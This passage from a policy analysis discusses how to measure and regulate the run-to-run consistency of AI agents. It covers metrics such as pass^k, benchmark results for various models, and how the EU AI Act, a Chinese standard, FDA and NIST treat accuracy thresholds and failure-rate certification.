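Some measures of consistency have the same property. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency on a task as

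$$(2p-1)^2=1-4p(1-p)$$

and average it over tasks. It equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The group, which is at Princeton University and includes Arvind Narayanan, publishes results for 15 agents. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The top-ranked agent succeeds 74.6% of the time and scores 0.83. The researchers wanted a measure that was independent of accuracy, and they report accuracy beside it. A regulator who borrowed only the consistency score and set a minimum of 0.75 would accept both agents.

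*ChiProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild a circuit from experiments on its pins, found the same effect in newer models. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had small gaps between their two trials only because they scored near zero on both. GPT-6 Astra had an average gap of 15.4 percentage points but passed both trials on 27.8% of the tasks.

### Success on every run

When the test covers many letters, each letter has its own $p$. If the average pass rate is $m$, the law of total variance gives

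$$m(1-m)=\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]+\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The average pass rate determines the total on the left, but not how that total divides between variation among repeated runs of the same letter and the spread of $p$ across letters.

Suppose two systems each pass 80% of the time. One is erratic and has an 80% chance of passing on every letter. The other is patchy and always passes on 80% of letters and always fails on the rest. The total variance in scores is 0.16 for both, but it comes entirely from differences between runs on the same letter in the erratic system and from differences between letters in the patchy one.

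Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that distinguishes such systems. They call it pass^k, and it is the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, averaged over $M$ tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i^{\,k}$$

An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits programming, where an automatic test can pick out the attempt that works.

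| | Erratic system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Run-to-run variance, averaged over letters | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance of $p$ across letters | 0 | 0.16 |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |

These are the two extremes. Any other system with 80% average success has a pass^5 between 33% and 80%.

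A tester has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a letter passes $c$ of $n$ runs, Yao and colleagues take the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run passed:

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If six of eight runs pass, there are 56 ways to choose five of the eight, and all five runs passed in 6 of them, so the estimated chance of five passes in a row is 11%. Raising the observed pass rate to the fifth power instead gives 24%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average. For a letter with a true pass probability of 75%, the chance of five successes in a row is 24%, but a tester who used the shortcut with eight runs would report 33% on average. A rule based on pass^k should therefore specify the estimator.

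### Chance failure and systematic failure

The erratic and patchy systems each misjudge 20 letters in every 100, so a regulator who cares only about the number of errors has no reason to prefer either.

Rabanser and colleagues favour the patchy kind. They argue that an agent that always succeeds on a fixed set of tasks is "far more manageable" than one that might fail on any of them, because engineers can find the fault and operators can put guardrails around it. If all the letters that the patchy system misjudges are scans of handwritten notes, the hospital can send handwritten letters to a doctor and rely on the system for the rest. The erratic system is equally likely to misjudge any letter, so a doctor would have to check them all.

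But the patchy system fails the same people every time. If it misjudges letters about a rare disease, a patient with that disease gets the wrong score at every referral. With the erratic system, every patient bears the same risk, and a patient referred three times has only a 0.8% chance of getting a wrong score all three times.

The erratic system is also easier to improve without knowing what is wrong with it, because taking the middle score of several runs reduces chance errors but not systematic ones. With 11 independent runs, its middle score would pass about 99% of the time. This works only if nobody acts on the first answer. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent whose actions have side effects "does not get free retries". For example, once an agent has sent a payment, taking the middle result of further runs does not change what it sent.

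The case for the patchy system depends on identifying the letters it will misjudge before anyone uses the scores. A system can fail on the same letters every time without those letters sharing any visible feature, and agents don't reliably flag their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. On the customer-service tasks, most agents' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even modest ability to tell them apart.

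*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on tasks in simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for returned payments and charge the processing fees. All four models charged the fees twice, in 27 of 32 attempts overall, and in 23 of those attempts the customer ended up $344.20 short. Once the error is known, a bank could prevent it by checking for duplicate fees. A majority vote among runs, or even among the four models, would usually have selected the wrong result.

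The patchy system is therefore the better choice if the supplier can describe the letters it misjudges and the hospital has doctors to handle them. If the supplier cannot, the erratic system is probably better for a task like referral scoring, where reruns are cheap and harmless. In either case, the regulator needs the pass rate for each kind of letter and each group of patients, because both systems average 80%.

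### How consistent AI agents are

*τ-bench* tests agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while changing bookings or orders in a database. Software compares the final database with the correct one. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. A 61% chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of only 2%, so much of the failure was systematic. The gap between 61% and 25% shows that chance also played a large part.

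Researchers have since run similar tests on much stronger models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Huang and colleagues used 45 spreadsheet-completion tasks, with eight attempts at each. Rupawalla used 50 tasks, half with a single instruction and half with a conversation with a simulated employee.

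| Test | Model | Average success | Required successes in a row | Succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2% | 8 | 44.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.8% | 8 | 31.1% |
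| Rupawalla, single instruction | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 | 32.0% |
| Rupawalla, single instruction | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 8 | 0% |

The tests use different tasks, so the table does not rank models across tests. Models with similar averages on the same test can still differ widely in the last column. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 differ by 3 points in average success but by 13 points in how often they succeed eight times in a row.

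Two systems tested on Rupawalla's conversation tasks resemble the invented pair. GPT-6.1 Sol failed every attempt on 11 of the 25 tasks, passed every attempt on 5 and had mixed results on 9. Grok 4.7 failed every attempt on 3 tasks, passed every attempt on none and had mixed results on the other 22. Sol's success rate therefore varied more from task to task, while Grok's results varied more between attempts at the same task. Sol's average success rate was 42.5% and Grok's was 36.5%.

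### Whether consistency has kept up with average success

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

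This finding partly reflects the formula for outcome consistency. If a model's success rate rises from 20% to 80% on every task, its outcome consistency stays at 0.36, because failing 80% of the time scores the same as succeeding 80% of the time. But its pass^5, which measures the consistency users care about, rises from 0.03% to 33%.

The score is also too high for erratic agents when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. The researchers deliberately chose this version to describe the runs they observed. A regulator who wants to know about future runs would need to correct for this bias.

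Other evidence suggests that stronger models gain more in consistency than in the range of tasks they can do. *APIFlow-Bench* gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that required long chains of dependent software calls. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42% to 86%. For the strongest models, pass^5 was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below average success, compared with 26.3 points for gpt-5.4-mini.

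*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method. The share solved in only one or two of the three attempts fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

These two studies mostly compare strong models with weak ones rather than follow one developer's models over time. A newer model is not always steadier. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the older gpt-5-mini lost 14.6 points, far fewer than gpt-5.4-mini.

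Training can also improve consistency directly. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business areas, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training mainly made it succeed more often on tasks it already solved occasionally. But in banking support, where the average gain was 14.5 points, the observed pass rate fell on 28 of 104 tasks, though some of those drops were probably due to chance.

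Whether consistency has kept up with single-run success depends on the measure and the type of work. On the tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, the strongest models succeed in five consecutive runs nearly as often as in a single run. On audit spreadsheets and customer requests, the best models' scores still drop by about 20 points or more when every attempt has to succeed.

Public data on the newest models are sometimes not detailed enough to show why a score rose. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of software engineering with three attempts at each of 60 tasks, Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate was 20 points higher than Fable 5.1's. The leaderboard publishes one pass rate per model and no results for individual tasks, so an outsider cannot calculate how much of the gain came from passing new tasks and how much from passing old ones more consistently. A regulator could solve this by requiring suppliers to file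 the result of every run.

### More runs or more letters

A tester with a budget for 1,000 runs could run 100 letters ten times each or 1,000 letters once. If the letters are a random sample of $M$ letters and each gets $N$ independent runs, the variance of the measured average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}\right)$$

Adding letters shrinks both terms in the brackets, while adding runs per letter shrinks only the second. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured average. The two invented systems have the following standard errors.

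| Test | Erratic system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 letters, one run each | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 letters, ten runs each | 1.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 letters, one run each | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

Repeating the letters does not improve the estimate for the patchy system, because every rerun gives the same result. The tester does not know which other letters the system would fail.

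A supplier who treats every run as a separate task will overstate the precision of the test. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. Rupawalla avoids this error by resampling whole tasks, keeping all eight attempts at each task together. Sol and Grok each made 200 attempts at the conversation tasks, but the 95% interval for Sol's average success rate runs from 25.5% to 59.5%, and Grok's from 27.5% to 45.5%. Sol's interval is nearly twice as wide because its successes are concentrated in fewer tasks. The test is too small to show which has the higher average.

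One run per letter gives the most precise average for a fixed total number of runs, but it cannot distinguish an erratic system from a patchy one. With two runs of each letter, the erratic system would give one pass and one failure on about 32% of letters, and the patchy system on none. Estimating pass^5 without assumptions about how $p$ varies takes at least five runs per letter.

Even then, eight runs give only a rough estimate of a single letter's failure rate. A letter that passes all eight could still have a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. The tester can describe the spread across letters fairly well but cannot be sure which letters are unreliable.

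For the referral system, adding a letter to the test takes more work than adding a run. The panel of doctors has to agree on a score for each letter once, and software can then mark any number of runs against it. A sensible test would use as many letters as the panel has time for and run each one perhaps five or ten times. The letters must also come from the right input mix. As Milletarì and Kundu note, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative set of tasks, so a thousand runs of each letter from a city hospital would reveal little about the system's performance at a rural clinic.

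## What current AI rules and standards require

The main rules and guidance on AI set no general limit on run-to-run variability. They do require or recommend performance tests, and they differ in how many of the six parts of a limit they specify. The table compares the EU's AI Act; GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard on the security of generative AI services; FDA's guidance on medical devices that contain AI; and NIST's guidance on evaluating language models.

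| Part of a limit | EU AI Act | Chinese standard | FDA | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Supplier documents it | Left to the supplier | Company files it, with any planned changes | Evaluator reports it |
| Quantity measured | Supplier chooses | Fixed: whether an answer contains a listed risk | Company proposes, FDA reviews | Evaluator chooses |
| Input mix | Must suit the intended purpose | Partly fixed: minimum number of questions per risk | Company proposes, FDA reviews | Evaluator chooses |
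| Statistic | Supplier chooses | Fixed: share of answers that pass | Company proposes, FDA reviews | Evaluator chooses |
| Threshold | "Appropriate" | Fixed: 90% | Case by case | None |
| Confidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Asks for confidence intervals | Explains how to calculate it |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its main duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems. Articles 9 and 15 cover testing and accuracy but set no numerical values for either. Article 9 requires suppliers to test a system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Article 15 requires the system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and the supplier to declare that level, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*).

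Because the threshold must be "prior defined", a supplier cannot choose it after seeing the test results. If the referral system's supplier finds that 78% of scores fall within 10 points of the doctors' panel, it cannot then set the threshold at 75%. It could still have chosen 75% before testing, and an authority that objected would have to argue that the figure was not appropriate.

The Act also does not specify a confidence level. Suppose the supplier sets a threshold of 80%, tests 50 letters and finds that 42 scores (84%) are close enough. The supplier can then be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 73%. If 840 out of 1,000 scores are close enough, that lower bound rises to about 82%. Both results exceed the threshold, but only the second is good evidence that the system meets it.

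The duty to declare a level may matter more than the threshold. Once the supplier declares 84% in the instructions, a hospital or an inspector can test the system against that figure. Gambling regulators similarly check the theoretical return of a slot machine, which the designer chooses. But a declared accuracy doesn't show how much results vary between repeat runs. The erratic system, which has an 80% chance of passing on any letter, and the patchy one, which always fails on the same 20% of letters, would both declare 80%. The Act does not require a repeatability limit, though the supplier could add one to its instructions and hospitals might well ask for it.

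### What "consistently" could mean

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle". Article 9 requires testing to ensure that they "perform consistently for their intended purpose". The Act does not explain what has to stay the same. It could be the answer, so that a letter scores 72 on every run, or the level of performance, so that 84% of scores are close to the panel's this year and next year.

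A system can pass under one of these readings and fail under the other. A system that always repeats the same wrong score gives consistent answers. The erratic system performs at a consistent level, although two runs on the same letter disagree about a third of the time on whether the score is acceptable.

The wording of Article 15 favours the second reading. "In those respects" ties consistency to accuracy and the other two qualities, and "throughout their lifecycle" suggests a period of months or years. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, supports this reading by interpreting the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as demanding resilience against disruptions to performance. A rule requiring identical answers would also keep every system that samples its output out of high-risk uses. The adverb "consistently" is weak grounds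 for inferring such a rule, which inspectors stated explicitly when they wanted it for drug factories.

The first reading also has some support. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that occur within them, and a 17-point gap between two runs of the same letter is an inconsistency in the ordinary sense. Article 9 refers to the intended purpose, which for the referral system is to rank patients. If the ranking changes whenever a clerk resubmits the letters, the system arguably does not perform consistently for that purpose, even if its average accuracy is stable.

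The most workable interpretation seems to be that variation counts against a system when it interferes with the system's purpose. This would restrict variation in the urgency score but allow the summary's wording to vary. Courts have not ruled on this because the duties do not apply yet.

### When the duties begin, and who checks them

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems embedded in products under EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later deadline.

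The referral system would probably be a medical device, because its score informs decisions about a patient's care. That would give its supplier until August 2028 to comply. Even then, Article 15 may not apply in full. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the Commission must adopt further legislation specifying which of the Act's requirements may be limited for AI in regulated products.

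Article 43 determines who checks compliance. In some cases it is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, map the possibilities:

- For biometric systems, a supplier that fully applies harmonised standards may choose between checking its own system and using a notified body. Without such standards, it must use a notified body.
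- For the other listed fields, including employment, education and law enforcement, the supplier checks its own system.
- For AI in products such as medical devices, machinery and toys, the supplier follows the procedure in the law on that product, with the AI Act's requirements added.
- For vehicles and some other products, no assessment against the AI Act currently applies.

A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the tool has passed. A notified body would probably have to assess the referral system, since EU law requires this for most software that informs treatment.

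Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which assesses the organisations that test and certify products, but write here in a personal capacity. They criticise the Act for borrowing its procedures from product law. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment, and they argue that this neglects risks specific to AI. For example, two machines might contain the same unreliable vision model, but only the one with more dangerous moving parts would need an outside check.

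They also question whether procedures written for other products are suitable for assessing AI, and note that the choice of procedure affects which bodies may do the assessment and what requirements those bodies must meet. They warn that serious flaws here could directly endanger health, safety and fundamental rights.

This criticism is especially relevant to a limit on variability, because an assessor who has spent years checking technical files and quality systems may not know whether ten runs per letter are enough. But the Commission had a sensible reason for borrowing the procedures: to avoid assessing the same product twice. A medical device assessor also knows more than an AI specialist about what happens to a patient whose appointment is delayed by a month. The better remedy is probably to require the existing bodies to have statistical expertise.

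### The missing standards on accuracy and robustness

Harmonised standards could supply the details that the Act leaves open. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the corresponding legal requirements, unless they can show otherwise.

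The Commission announced such a citation for EN 18286:2026 on 19 October 2026, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard covers quality management, meaning how a supplier organises its work, so a supplier could follow it carefully and still sell a system whose scores vary by 20 points. The risk management standard is at an earlier stage, since CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft for consultation in May.

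Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. The standards committee originally planned to cover both in one document, prEN 18229-2, which the *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor AESIA, still mentions as an important reference. The committee has since split them into separate standards. The project list in the *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on both began on 4 August 2026 and lists no published draft of either.

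The subject of the old document seems to have changed to transparency. DIN lists a draft of it under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an EU-funded guide to standards work, also lists the document under a title about transparency. A supplier who orders the draft to learn about accuracy limits probably won't find them there.

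The only public indication so far of the accuracy standard's content is a short abstract on StandICT.eu, which describes "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for accuracy that are not specific to any sector. A standard covering exam marking, recruitment and joint pain can hardly set one threshold for all of them. It will more likely set out how suppliers should choose a metric and report the result. It could still fix some parts of a limit that do not depend on the sector, such as the confidence level and a minimum number of repeat runs.

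International standards might help with the statistics. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists a February draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. European bodies can adopt international standards, but the Commission wants new standards where the international text does not match the Act.

### Who would choose the number

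CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. It called for the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and for public access to the committee's minutes.

The European Commission replied that its staff attend the committee's meetings as observers and assess each finished standard against the law. The Commission does not draft the standards, and it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and meets the law's requirements. It had also told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

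The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. It also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. Two days later, the Ombudsman publicised the decision as a request to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

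The dispute matters more for a numerical limit than for most technical details, because a threshold for the referral system determines how many patients may get a wrong score. OIML would call that a policy decision. If a committee sets the threshold, patients have good reason to want to know who argued for it. Letting each supplier set it would avoid a secretive committee but make the decision even harder to see.

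There may also be less time to object. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards covered by an exceptional decision can skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. The committee then leaves any comments for the next version. If the committee handled the accuracy standard this way, a hospital that considered a limit too lax might have to wait until the second edition for a change.

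### China's pass marks

The Chinese standard, which took effect in November 2025, specifies far more than the AI Act. It lists 31 risks in generated content, such as discrimination and privacy violations, and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them. Reviewers take a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Separate tests check that the model refuses dangerous questions and answers harmless ones.

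| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | What a bare pass shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | True rate above about 88% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | True rate above about 92% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | True refusal rate below about 8% |

The last column follows from the sample size. For 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, the lower bound is approximately

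$$0.90-1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{1000}}=0.884$$

A model would need about 916 acceptable answers to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 90%, but the standard does not require this. A model with a true rate of 89% has about a 17% chance of passing, and one at 88% has about a 3% chance, so a single test is fairly good at detecting models that are clearly below 90%. But if a supplier could repeat the test with new samples until the model passed, a model at 89% would have about a 60% chance of passing within five attempts.

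The average can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. In a bank of 2,000, 20 questions are 1% of the total, so a model could give an unacceptable answer to every question on one risk and lose only about one percentage point. The hospital would have the same problem if rare diseases made up 1% of its test letters.

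The test uses each sampled question once, so it cannot distinguish an erratic model, which may fail on any question, from a patchy one, which always fails on certain questions. Suppose one model of each kind has a true rate of 90% harmless answers. Someone who asks the erratic model the same question three times has a 27% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with 10% for someone who asks the patchy model a random question three times.

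The paired refusal tests are worth copying because a model that refused everything would pass the test on dangerous questions but fail the one on harmless questions. A regulator that limits variation in the referral summaries could similarly require a minimum amount of detail, so that suppliers cannot comply by leaving out the doses.

### FDA's approach to AI devices

FDA reviews the evidence for each device and does not set one accuracy threshold for all AI. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, FDA asks companies to describe their test data and report performance with confidence intervals, overall and for relevant patient groups. It also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after sale. For the referral system, the supplier would propose most of the six parts and FDA would decide whether they were adequate.

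FDA's policy on planned changes comes closer to a numerical limit. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests each must pass. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The referral system's plan might allow a new version to shift the average score by at most 2 points and require its standard deviation to be at most 1.2 times the old version's.

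Such a plan works only if the company controls the change. Suppose the referral system's supplier rents its language model from another developer, which then replaces the model. The supplier may not have known enough about the new model to describe it in advance. It could still run the plan's tests before switching if the developer kept the old model available long enough.

FDA has set complete numerical limits for a device that measures something simpler, the integrated continuous glucose monitor, which reports blood sugar from a sensor under the skin. The regulation sets separate limits for readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The company must calculate the share of these readings that fall within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a reference measurement, and the lower 95% confidence bound for that share must exceed 85%. For the share within 40 milligrams per decilitre, the lower bound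 must exceed 98%.

This regulation specifies the quantity, statistic, threshold and confidence level, and the 40-milligram rule works as a tail limit. A version for urgency scores might require 85% to be within 10 points of the panel's score and 98% within 30. The 98% requirement would still allow the system that scores an urgent letter 10 once in 100 runs, because 99% of its scores are fine. The larger obstacle is establishing a reference score, because doctors disagree about the urgency of a letter, whereas a laboratory can measure blood sugar accurately.

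Generative AI is a harder case, and FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about it at the committee's first meeting, in November 2024. The agenda covered what evidence companies should provide before selling a device and how they should monitor it afterwards. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered generative AI for mental health. The committee's role is advisory, so its discussions set no binding limits on companies.

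### NIST's statistical guidance

NIST does not approve AI systems, and its evaluation guidance is voluntary. Its January 2026 draft covers how to choose an automated benchmark for language models, run it and report the results. NIST's February report adds statistical models for estimating accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

In a simple model of this kind, system $i$ has an ability $a_i$ and question $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$. The probability $p_{ij}$ of a correct answer satisfies

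$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_i-b_j$$

A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. If the tester treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider population, they can use the statistical model to estimate performance on untested questions. Repeat runs help the tester distinguish a hard question from an unlucky run.

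The extra precision comes from assumptions, including that a question that is hard for one system is hard for the others. That would be wrong if one referral system did poorly on handwritten letters and another on rare diseases. A regulator using such a model would need to check its predictions against letters the tester had set aside.

A regulator that sets a limit could use NIST's guidance for the confidence requirement. The AI Act allows this, because Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage measurement methods in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities.

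### Limits before sale or monitoring afterwards

Regulators also have to decide when to apply a limit. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) argued for an agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) argued that medical regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and less on planning for future changes to an algorithm.

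One argument for setting a limit before sale is that monitoring finds a fault only after it has affected someone. A regulator also has more influence before sale, because the supplier wants approval and will do more tests to get it, whereas withdrawing a system that forty hospitals rely on would disrupt their appointments. This second argument is weaker where suppliers assess their own systems, because they do not need outside approval.

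Supporters of monitoring can reply that no test before sale covers everything. Suppose the referral system makes a dangerous error on one letter in 20,000. A test of 3,000 letters has an 86% chance of finding no such error, but if forty hospitals process a million letters a year between them, the error affects about 50 patients a year. Monitoring could reveal a pattern that the supplier had almost no chance of seeing before sale. The model may also change after sale, and so may the letters, for example when a new disease appears.

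However, monitoring detects only the errors that people notice and report. If staff notice one in ten of those 50 errors, the first report will arrive after about ten weeks on average, when the system will have misjudged about ten patients. A patient whose appointment is wrongly delayed may never learn that the score was wrong. Reporting of drug side effects has a similar weakness, although a patient who faints after taking a tablet knows that something went wrong.

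The case for testing before sale is stronger for run-to-run variability than for rare errors. The supplier can measure the spread cheaply, without a panel of doctors. The spread is almost impossible to detect in ordinary use, because the hospital scores each letter only once and even a log of a million scores contains no repeat runs. The hospital could tell from the log that the average had fallen, but not that the same letter would have scored 17 points higher on another run.

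Monitoring can cover variability too if the hospital creates the missing data by scoring some letters twice. Each week, it could resubmit 100 randomly chosen letters soon after they were first scored, without acting on the second result. Suppose the approved run-to-run standard deviation is 3 and an update raises it to 4. If the scores follow a bell curve, an alarm set to give one false alarm per 100 weeks on average would have about a 96% chance of catching the change in the first week.

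European and US policy already combines testing before sale with monitoring afterwards. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to do both, and in September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. Neither requires the routine reruns that would reveal a change in variability.

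## Proposals to certify an AI system's failure rate

Two proposals from 2026 would limit how often an AI system fails instead of how much its outputs vary. Both would require the supplier to show that the failure rate is below a number fixed before the test. One tests the system on slightly altered inputs, and the other on a sample of ordinary cases.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of input changes that the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera lens or different wording in a letter. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society accepts in return for mobility. The supplier would then use a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system would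 pass if this bound were no higher than the authority's limit.

The tool, called RoMA, works on systems that choose among labels and give a confidence for each. Suppose a version of the referral system labels letters "urgent" or "routine". To test it on one urgent letter, the supplier would follow these steps:

1. Make many random variations of the letter, say 1,000, within the permitted range.
2. Run the system on each variation and record the highest confidence it gives to a wrong label, in this case "routine".
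3. Check whether these confidence values follow a bell curve. If they do not, try to make them fit one with a Box-Cox transformation, which raises every value to a suitable power.
4. Use their average and standard deviation to calculate how often a variation would push the wrong label past the threshold for choosing it.

If the confidence in "routine" averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, a value that high occurs about one time in a billion. RoMA can therefore produce a very small probability even if no failure was observed.

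The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the values follow a bell curve. Suppose one variation in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the system 90% confident in "routine". A sample of 1,000 variations has a 90% chance of missing it, and the remaining values could fit a bell curve perfectly. The tool would then report one failure in a billion when the true rate is one in 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

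An extension called gRoMA applies RoMA to a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It includes only inputs that the system classified correctly before anyone altered them. A referral system that mislabels one urgent letter in five could still get an excellent result, as long as rewording rarely changes its correct answers. A regulator would need a separate limit on errors on unaltered inputs.

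### The braking case study

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's target of one failure per billion hours and divide it among three causes of failure: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They weight each cause by how often the car encounters it.

For example, suppose glare affects 10% of driving, lens scratches affect 1%, and noise is always present. The authority could allow a failure rate of 4 in a billion for glare, 10 in a billion for scratches and 0.5 in a billion for noise. The weighted total is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5, or 1 in a billion. If the system exceeds its allowance for glare, the engineers know which images to use for retraining.

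The case study is a proof of concept and contains no measured failure rate. It is hard to see how the procedure could deliver one at this level. To allow for the limited number of images, gRoMA adds a margin $t$ to the average, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For a chance of error of $\alpha$, the number of images needed is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

With 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 images, so the procedure is feasible for targets around 1%. The margin cannot exceed the target, so a target of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the estimated failure probability for every image is zero. Counting failures directly would require about 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is 500 million times fewer but still impractical. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative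 and might prevent a sufficiently safe system from passing.

### The comparison with exact verification

The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compares RoMA with an algorithm called Exact Count. Exact Count divides the range of possible inputs into smaller and smaller regions until it can classify each one as safe or unsafe. This gives the true failure probability, but the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network.

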